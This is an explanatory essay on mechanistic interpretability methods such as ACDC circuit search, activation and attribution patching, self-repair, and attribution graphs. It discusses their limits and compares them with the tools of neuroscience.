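This has to hold for every K, but 26 heads have 67 million subsets, each of which must be tested on many sentences. The researchers tested samples instead. Removing random sets, or whole types of head, produced only small gaps. They then searched for the widest gap by adding heads to K one at a time, and reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The sets this search found mixed heads from several types and made no obvious sense. So the best-known circuit in a small language model passed the checks its discoverers would naturally think of but failed under an automated search.

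With full access, each experiment takes almost no effort, but the number of possible experiments grows so fast that researchers still have to choose. They need an idea of what to try, and faster data doesn't speed up the thinking that produces one.

### Searching one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated some of this choosing. They divide circuit research into three steps: picking a behaviour and a way to measure it, deciding how finely to divide the network, and patching repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need. Their program, ACDC, automates the third step. It treats GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 connections between components, and takes two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and a "corrupted" set that doesn't.

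1. ACDC starts at the output and takes one incoming connection.
2. It replaces what that connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection for good. Otherwise it puts the connection back.
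5. It goes on to the next connection, working back towards the input.

This method is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step and never reconsiders. It needs about 32,000 tests. Trying every subset of the connections would take 2^32,000 tests, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

One of the test cases for ACDC, an automatic search, was a circuit in GPT-2 small that researchers had already found by hand. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which the researchers had found, and recovered all five types of component.

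ACDC's greedy search can miss a head when two heads can do the same job. Removing the first one it tests changes nothing, because the other still does the job, so ACDC deletes it. The other head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit includes only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues noticed in one of their cases that the order affected the result.

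ACDC failed at some settings. Two of the test networks were tiny and had been compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC did badly on both when it patched in values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it patched in zeros. On the name task it did worse with logit difference than with KL divergence, while on a task about completing the documentation of a computer function it did best with a measure designed for that task. Researchers can pick the right settings when they already know the circuit, but they usually want to use ACDC to find circuits that nobody has found yet.

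### How hard the search is in principle

A cleverer program might do better than ACDC. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how much better any program could do. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each layer feeds the next, like the MLP parts of a language model. Their basic problem is to find, given a network M, an input x and a size limit u, a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists.

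They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists, because a fast method for one would lead to fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. In the worst case, the time that known methods need grows very rapidly with the size of the problem, much as the number of subsets does.

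| Question about a network | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to every input in one list and weakly to every input in another? | Easy |
| Does a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Does one reproduce the output on every possible input? | Harder still |
| Would removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
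| Would patching some set of at most u neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron it can't do without? | Easy |

Finding which neurons respond to what is easy because a program can record the neurons and check them one by one, so observability is enough. The hard questions require finding the right combination of neurons. They remain hard in shallow networks, and even when a roughly minimal circuit would do, since Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation.

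The last question in the table is easy because a program can delete neurons one after another until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit still works and contains at least one neuron it needs, though it may also contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They think ACDC is good at finding these circuits, and that this explains why its results are often useful but larger than necessary or unfaithful on new inputs.

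Assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, these worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every network, but not that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van is also hard in the worst case, but companies routinely plan good routes. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they read the patchy record of circuit discovery as evidence against it. They also point out that programs for solving other NP-complete problems often do well in practice, and that researchers could translate questions about a single input into a form those programs accept.

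The hardness theorems apply to biology too. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding a cognitive system from its circuits is computationally hard even without the practical obstacles. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments would therefore face the same kind of difficulty that network researchers face now. This counts more against the strong conclusion, that people will understand the largest models in time, than against the modest one, that progress will be faster than in biology.

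### States the network never enters

Researchers also have to interpret each experiment, and one that goes exactly to plan can still mislead because patching may put a network in a state it never reaches by itself. In the stairwell network, for example, the patch gave A = 1 and B = 1, a combination that no setting of the switches produces. The experiment still correctly showed what B does, because the network processes that state in the same way as ordinary ones. Researchers can't count on this in larger networks.

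Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily a patch can move activations outside their natural region. Suppose the values of two units always stay within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They prove that some patch of this kind will leave the natural region whenever that region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, unless it is a box lined up with the axes.

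Grant and colleagues then tested three widely used interventions, two of them on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a program to find the directions worth patching. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the published conclusions wrong, because a change in a direction that later layers ignore is harmless.

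Their small constructed network shows how an intervention can mislead researchers. It sorts inputs into class A or class B using three hidden units, and the third unit is inactive for every natural input of either class. When they add the average difference between A and B to a class B input, the answer changes to A, as a researcher would hope. For one of the two class B inputs, though, the answer changes only because the third unit has switched on. The experiment appears to confirm a theory about how the network recognises class A, even though the network never uses this mechanism on natural inputs. In an extended version, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. To be sure of catching such cases, a researcher would have to test every possible context, which nobody can do.

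Makelov and colleagues found a related problem in real language models. Suppose a component has two units. The first is 1 for one prompt and −1 for another, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. The component therefore doesn't help the model distinguish the prompts. If a researcher patches the whole component with its activation from the first prompt, the second prompt's activation changes from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output correctly stays the same.

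Now suppose she patches only along the diagonal, the direction that goes up equally in both units. The first prompt has a value of 0.71 along this diagonal and the second has −0.71. Raising the second prompt's value to match means adding 1 to each unit, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The later layers respond to the change in the second unit, and the output flips. This happens because the diagonal combines the first unit, which carries the information but has no influence on the output, with the second, which influences the output but doesn't carry the information. She could wrongly conclude that the network stores the difference between the prompts along the diagonal.

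DAS looks for directions that change the output, so it tends to find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues used it on the name task and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues think similar directions exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components. The same effect may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that a language model recalls, even when that layer doesn't store the fact.

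One remedy is to patch the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to this illusion than the inside of an MLP. They also want evidence beyond a changed output, such as a check that known components write to and read from the direction. Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, the penalty cut the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 and left accuracy above 99 per cent. It also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They say the penalty lowers the risk without removing it, and recommend that researchers report how far their interventions stray from natural activations and repeat them in different contexts.

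### Parts that cover for one another

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, since these heads write the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They found that eight backup heads, which normally do little for this task, had started to copy the name instead. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

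Dropout turned out not to be necessary. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score drops when the researchers replace the layer's output with its value on other prompts. They drew the replacements from 15 other prompts because any single one gave a noisy result.

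The total effect of removing a layer ought to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing it also removes anything that later layers build from it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, when the attention heads of layer 18 were ablated, those of layer 20 added more to the score than before. Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the right answer, and a later layer adds an extra 1.5 when the first is missing. Ablating the first layer then lowers the score by only 0.5, and the researcher concludes that the layer hardly matters.

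The repair is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues note that ablation still lowers the score on average. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which tests several families of models, also describes the repair as imperfect and noisy, and traces it to more than one mechanism.

Geneticists also face this problem, because an organism can often get by without a gene when a related gene does similar work. Network researchers have better ways of dealing with it. The backup heads' weights stay fixed during the experiment, and the heads compensate only because their input changes. A researcher can therefore hold every later component at its original value, which blocks the compensation and reveals the direct effect, or let the compensation happen and see exactly which parts changed. A geneticist can't hold the rest of a mouse constant in this way. Combinations remain a difficulty,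 since finding every backup means removing groups of heads, including the backups themselves.

### Scores that depend on the method

The stairwell network also shows how the choice of ablation affects a faithfulness score. Suppose someone claims that unit B is the whole circuit, and we test this by ablating A, the only other unit. With A at zero, Light is −2B, so the bulb never comes on, which is right for two of the four switch settings. With A at its average value of 1, Light is 1 − 2B, so the bulb is on unless both switches are up, which is right for three of the four. The same claim therefore scores 50 per cent under zero ablation and 75 per cent under mean ablation. The mean-ablation score is higher because B only has to turn the light off at the right time, whereas under zero ablation it also has to turn the light on.

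Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed how researchers test circuits in language models. They found that scores were highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in how researchers ablated the rest of the model. They concluded that a published score partly reflects the researchers' methods, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. The 87 per cent for the name circuit was measured with mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names, so it can't be compared directly with a score that another team got with zero ablation.

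The circuit may also change with the method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which a popular discovery method that uses gradients to approximate patching gave markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrased the prompts. The 2026 paper proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the set of example prompts changes by a limited amount. Miller and colleagues ask for more precise claims about what a circuit is supposed to do, and have released software that runs many kinds of ablation efficiently, so researchers can check whether a result holds under more than one kind.

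## What do gradients reveal that a wet lab cannot measure?

Patching every component of a network takes a separate run for each one. A single backward pass instead gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change with each activation and weight. A wet lab has no equivalent measurement for living tissue.

### One pass for every rate

With both switches up, the rates in the stairwell network were 1 for A, −2 for B and −1 for the left switch. The program finds them like this:

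1. The program runs the network forward and saves the values. Both units are above zero, so each passes on small changes in its input in full.
2. It reads the rates for A and B off the formula for the light, A − 2B.
3. For the left switch, it multiplies each unit's rate by the weight from the switch to that unit and adds the results.
4. It does the same for the right switch, reusing the rates for A and B.

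The method takes little computation because it reuses rates. In a deep network, the program works back layer by layer, and each layer's rates depend only on rates the program has already found. The whole sweep takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many values the network has. Finding the rate for a weight takes one more multiplication. For the weight from the left switch to B, the rate is the switch's value times B's rate, or −2. Developers train networks with these rates, so the standard software already computes them.

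Calculating a gradient requires the strength of every connection, the exact formula of every unit, and the value of every unit on the given input. Nobody has all of this for a piece of brain. To get the same numbers, a neuroscientist would have to nudge neurons one at a time and measure the change in output. The nudges would have to be small, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes.

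Noise would make it very slow to measure a gradient in an animal by nudging one neuron at a time. Suppose the output varies by 20 per cent from trial to trial and the nudge changes it by 1 per cent. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so getting it down to 0.5 per cent takes (20 / 0.5)² = 1,600 trials. At one trial a second, a million neurons would take about 50 years, and the animal would change in the meantime. Bigger nudges would be easier to detect, and nudging random groups of neurons together would save time, but the experiment would then measure something other than the gradient. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls researchers' access to and control over artificial minds "simply not possible in biological systems", and for gradients that seems right.

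### Building an input for one unit

Feature visualisation, which Olah uses to find out what a unit detects, depends on gradients. The program starts with a noise image and repeatedly runs a backward pass from the unit to the image, changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Nudging each one separately for 500 steps would take about 75 million runs, or almost nine days at 100 runs a second. With gradients, the same job takes 500 forward and backward passes.

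In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah adds that researchers can't list in advance everything a unit might detect. With photographs, they can test only the ideas they already have, whereas feature visualisation would reveal that a unit detects a watermark even if nobody had suspected it.

Olah's causal claim, that whatever appears in the image made the unit respond more, is sound, but the image may not show what the unit does on ordinary inputs. Suppose a unit's activation is e + 5t, where e measures how much of a dog's ear is in the picture and t measures an odd texture that never occurs in photographs. The unit is an ear detector on every photograph, but gradient ascent will fill the image with the texture, because the texture raises the activation five times as fast. Patching has the same problem when it puts a network into a state it never reaches by itself.

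Optimising an input can produce images that would not occur naturally. Olah notes that people used this method to discover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Constraints that keep the image natural reduce the problem but, as he admits, also shape the result.

A single image produced by feature visualisation may also show only part of what a unit does. Superposition can make a unit respond to unrelated things, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers have found neurons like this in brains too. If a unit responds to both cars and cats, gradient ascent may produce only a car. Starting from different noise may reveal the cats, and researchers can check the results against photographs that excite the unit. Feature visualisation can suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought of, but it provides only weak evidence for them.

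### Borrowing a gradient for an animal

Neuroscientists can't compute the gradient of a biological neuron, but they can use the gradient of a model of it. They show an animal many images, record the neuron's responses, and train an artificial network to predict them. Then they use the network's gradient to build an image that should excite the neuron, and show it to the animal. Olah worried that such an image may contain things that excite only the model.

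This could happen even when the experiment appears to succeed. For example, let x be the strength of an edge in the image and y the strength of a texture, and suppose the real neuron fires at a rate of 2x and ignores the texture. In the training images, x and y are always equal, so a model that predicts x + y gets every image right.

The researchers now search for the best image under a limit on total contrast, x² + y² = 1. The model's gradient is the same for x and y, so the search ends at x = y = 0.71, where the model predicts a response of 1.41. When they show this image to the animal, the neuron fires at 2 × 0.71 = 1.41, exactly as predicted. But half of the image is irrelevant, and an edge without any texture would have raised the response to 2.

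Researchers can show the image to the animal to learn whether the neuron responds to it. To find out which parts of the image matter, they have to remove them one at a time and record again while the cell is still available. If they removed the texture, the neuron would still fire at 1.41 but the model would predict 0.71, which would expose the model's mistake. In an artificial network, the extra experiment would be unnecessary because the unit's own gradient with respect to the texture would be zero.

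### Estimating a patch without running it

Gradients also give a cheap estimate of activation patching. Nanda's name for the shortcut is attribution patching. A researcher runs the network on the original prompt and on the contrasting prompt, saving the activations each time, and then runs one backward pass on the original. For every component,

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on the original) × gradient

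Two forward passes and one backward pass thus cover all the components. This saves little time for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, where exact patching takes a second or two, but a great deal for neurons in large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Patching them all at 100 runs a second would take ten months.

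The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. This assumption can fail for a unit that outputs max(0, a − 1), because its output stays at 0 until a reaches 1 and then rises at a rate of 1.

| Change in a | True change in output | Gradient at the start | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From 3 to 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

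The first row is the serious one because researchers never check a component with an estimate of zero. An overestimate does little harm, since they normally check the components with the largest estimates by patching them exactly.

The choice of score can also make gradients miss effects throughout the network. KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues used in their circuit search, is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect for any component. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists the need for non-zero gradients and approximation errors among the weaknesses of existing methods, and proposes equations that isolate each part's contribution.

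### Why the estimates go wrong

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for important components that attribution patching misses, and found two common causes.

Gradients can badly underestimate the effect of a patch when attention is saturated. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and the first scores 7 points higher, its share is 0.999. A patch that reverses the scores lowers that share to 0.001, a fall of 0.998. But the share barely responds to small changes at the starting point, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.013. The remedy is to recalculate the shares exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all the heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

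The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score directly but takes away 9.5 through its influence on later layers, a pattern like the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described. The true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that contributes to the cancellation stops the direct and indirect parts from nearly cancelling. One neuron that this method recovered had a direct effect 12 times as large as its total effect.

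They tested the methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs it took to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every other approximate method they tried, and the two remedies improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on a random pair of prompts. The set of test prompts was small, because finding the true effects takes the billions of runs that the method is meant to avoid. When those runs are impractical, they suggest patching random groups of the low-ranked components to put an upper limit on the effect of any component the method missed.

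Finding the important components is easier than measuring their effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects.

One study attributes most of the error in gradient estimates of a patch's effect to the way the rest of the network responds, and relatively little to the patched component. A correction based only on the curvature of the component's own formula gave errors above 750 per cent, much worse than no correction. The study's method measures how the gradient changes along the direction of the patch, through the entire downstream network. If the output were a² and the patch moved a from 1 to 3, the true change would be 8, but the gradient would predict 4. The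 curvature term, which accounts for the change in the gradient, adds the missing 4.

This does nothing for the unit max(0, a − 1), because its slope and curvature are both zero at a = 0. Splitting the patch into five steps and recomputing the slope at the start of each gives slopes of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and an estimate of 1.8, close to the true 2. Zhang and Wang tried both versions on real models.

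| Model and task | Plain estimate: error (%) | One correction (%) | Five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

Five steps give good estimates on the name task, except in Pythia-410M, where the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect but only the 27th-largest estimated effect. The correction raised its estimated rank to 12th.

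The errors on factual questions hardly change. Averaging the slope over ten steps along the path did no better for Pythia-410M, with an error of 63.9 per cent. With enough steps, that average must converge on the true effect, so either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path or something besides curvature is causing the error. Zhang and Wang also count ten backward passes per head for the five-step version, whereas patching the head directly takes one forward pass. Unless heads can share passes, there seems to be little reason to use the estimate.

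A newer method, described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses experiments to correct the estimates. On any one prompt, the estimates for many components tend to be wrong in the same direction. The researchers therefore patch a small, representative sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, they raise all the others by 0.02. They use their remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

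With 256 exact patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this method cut the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time exactly patching only the components with the largest estimates. On the name task, it brought the total error below 1 per cent of the total effect in about 2 seconds per layer, while exact patching of the top estimates took 16 seconds. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings.

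Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error on some prompts and correcting for it on others. This reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual questions, but increased it by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who doesn't know whether the correction will help still has to run exact patching to find out.

### Tracing a single answer

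The third use of gradients is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from a particular prompt to a particular next word. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of nonlinear formulas by building a substitute network in which most of the formulas are linear for one prompt.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained why MLPs make a model's circuits hard to trace. An interpretable feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit made of neurons becomes too large to follow. Their solution was the transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations, a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation.

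Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea across layers. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of every MLP from that layer on. They trained up to 10 million features for a small model with 18 layers and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They then replaced the MLPs with these features and left attention unchanged. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was hard because they kept only prompts where the original model's top choice was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent.

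A match half of the time isn't good enough for explaining a given answer, so they make a local version for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record how much each attention head attends to each token. These attention patterns stay frozen.
2. They also freeze the numbers by which the model rescales its activations between steps.
3. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add the difference back as an "error node".

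The local version now gives exactly the original output on this prompt. It is linear apart from the features' own thresholds, so the gradient from one feature to another stays constant however large the change. The strength of an arrow in the graph is the first feature's activation times that gradient. For example, an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. The contributions arriving at a feature add up exactly to its input. Attribution patching also multiplies activations by gradients, but its result is approximate because it keeps the model's nonlinearities.

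The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The program removes those with little influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that favour an answer with D first, A second or G last, respectively. These combine into features for "DA" and then "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym that already has an N.

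Ameisen and colleagues tested this by going back to the original model and reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, as the graph implies. The "DA" group weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw these graphs for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work.

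### What the graphs leave out

A graph computed with attention frozen does not show why the model attends to one word rather than another. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because it acts by directing attention. Another of their prompts ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally. The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared before. It leaves out the more interesting step, in which an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

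Error nodes have no arrows leading into them, so any path traced back to one ends there. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. As a result, the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features. Familiar names switch off Claude's "can't answer" features, so an invented answer may depend on an inactive feature that the graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues can add such features by hand if they already suspect that these matter.

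The replacement model could give the right output by the wrong method, as could a network that neuroscientists train to imitate a neuron. Unlike a neuron, though, the original model is always available for comparison. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local version of the replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects in the replacement could end up badly wrong.

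An arithmetic example shows roughly how accurate the explanations are. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Reversing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had kept the estimated size and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

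## Does full access single out one correct explanation?

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) proposes that neuroscientists try their methods of analysis on artificial networks because these offer "full observability and perturbability." Biologists lack such full access even to *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

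She also warns that researchers may fail to explain an artificial network even with full access to it. A neuroscientist with a puzzling result can blame an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but these researchers can't. If they did fail, she writes, neuroscientists would learn that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017) had already tried something similar in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, testing whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce understanding if the data were complete. To check the results, they needed a system that experts already understood, so they chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator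 that reproduces the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulator (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour.

An engineering student could describe the chip in a few sentences. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and fetches the next one. The part that adds numbers consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead towards a description like this.

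| Method | What they did to the chip | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome analysis | Sorted transistors into types by their wiring | Several "types", though the chip has only one physical kind of transistor |
| Tuning curves | Compared each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly tuned transistors, but the five they display have no direct role in setting brightness |
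| Correlations | Compared the switching of 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs and strong ones across the group, as in brains |
| Local field potentials | Averaged the switching within each region | Brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Tested whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some real influences, but they missed one from the accumulator to the registers |
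| Dimensionality reduction | Summarised all the transistors in six patterns | The chip's clock and its read-write signal, but little about how it processes information |

They also did a lesion study, neuroscience's version of ablation. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. By their count, 1,565 of these lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors do small general jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and a lesion presumably stops one game because only that game's opening code needs the part. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the 186 include "Donkey Kong transistors".

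Jonas and Kording give several reasons why their analysis didn't recover the design. Each game uses many operations at once, so a lesion could disturb any of them. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had only repeated a single sum. The methods also didn't look for a hierarchy of parts within parts. Finally, nobody using the methods had the idea of an adder, so they couldn't search for one. Frégnac similarly complained that the Human Brain Project lacked concepts.

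The result counts less against network research than it seems to. Jonas and Kording had a simulator that allowed any experiment, but they mostly applied standard analyses and did little to follow them up. Wang and colleagues did better with the name circuit because their reference sentences isolated a single operation, as Jonas and Kording wanted. Jonas and Kording's study does suggest that poor data isn't the only thing slowing biology. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, compares the study of gene regulation to the chip experiment, because biologists have learned a great deal about complex traits but often lack a satisfying account of the gene networks behind them.

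Lindsay prefers neural networks to a microprocessor as a test of methods designed for brains. The units of a neural network add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, roughly as neurons do, so these methods are more likely to suit them. She also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. With a chip, knowing that it contains adders can steer an analyst towards the right answer, so uncovering a mechanism nobody had thought of is a harder test of a method.

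It is hard to judge an explanation when nobody knows the correct one. Lindsay proposes that researchers use their analysis to make a prediction and test it by experiment. For example, an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits might separate the activity that represents the digit from the activity that represents specks and blur in the image. If the analysis is right, removing the second kind should make the network read digits better. She ranks the possible results, from lowest to highest, as uninterpretable, a vague intuition, a testable prediction, and a prediction confirmed by experiment. She also wants researchers to choose their methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures.

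Wang and colleagues' prediction that an extra "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small gets the top grade. But a confirmed prediction supports every explanation that leads to the same prediction, and there may be many.

### One function, two arrangements of gates

The light in the stairwell follows a rule called exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute it in at least two ways. One arrangement checks that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. The other checks whether only the left switch is up or only the right one is.

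| Left | Right | At least one up | Both up | Only left up | Only right up | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two stairwell networks used these two arrangements, and their weights were enough to tell them apart. Now suppose training had produced a single network that contains all four units, with

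Light = (A − 2B) + (C + D)

The light's value is 2 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, so the network is correct. If a researcher removes either the pair C and D or the pair A and B, the remaining network still gets all four rows right. She therefore has two perfectly faithful circuits and two conflicting explanations of how the network works.

Patching helps in this case. With only the left switch up, the researcher sets A to zero. The explanation that uses only A and B predicts that the light goes off, but C still contributes 1 and the light stays on. That explanation is therefore incomplete, and a few more patches would show that the network uses both methods and adds the results. But she had to suspect that C and D mattered before she could interpret the result.

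### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how often this happens in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to list its possible explanations by computer, and they did so in two ways that match how researchers work on larger models.

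Starting from circuits, they

1. ran every sub-network that links the inputs to the output by itself, and kept those that always gave the right answer;
2. went through each kept circuit neuron by neuron, and listed every logic gate whose 0s and 1s they could read off the neuron's activation, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it.

They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

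Starting from algorithms, they

1. wrote down a formula for exclusive-or, with its intermediate gates (there are 56 such formulas up to a certain depth, and they tried two of them on this network);
2. tried every set of neurons as the place where the network might compute those gates;
3. swapped in the neurons' activations from other inputs, and checked whether the network's answer changed as the formula predicted.

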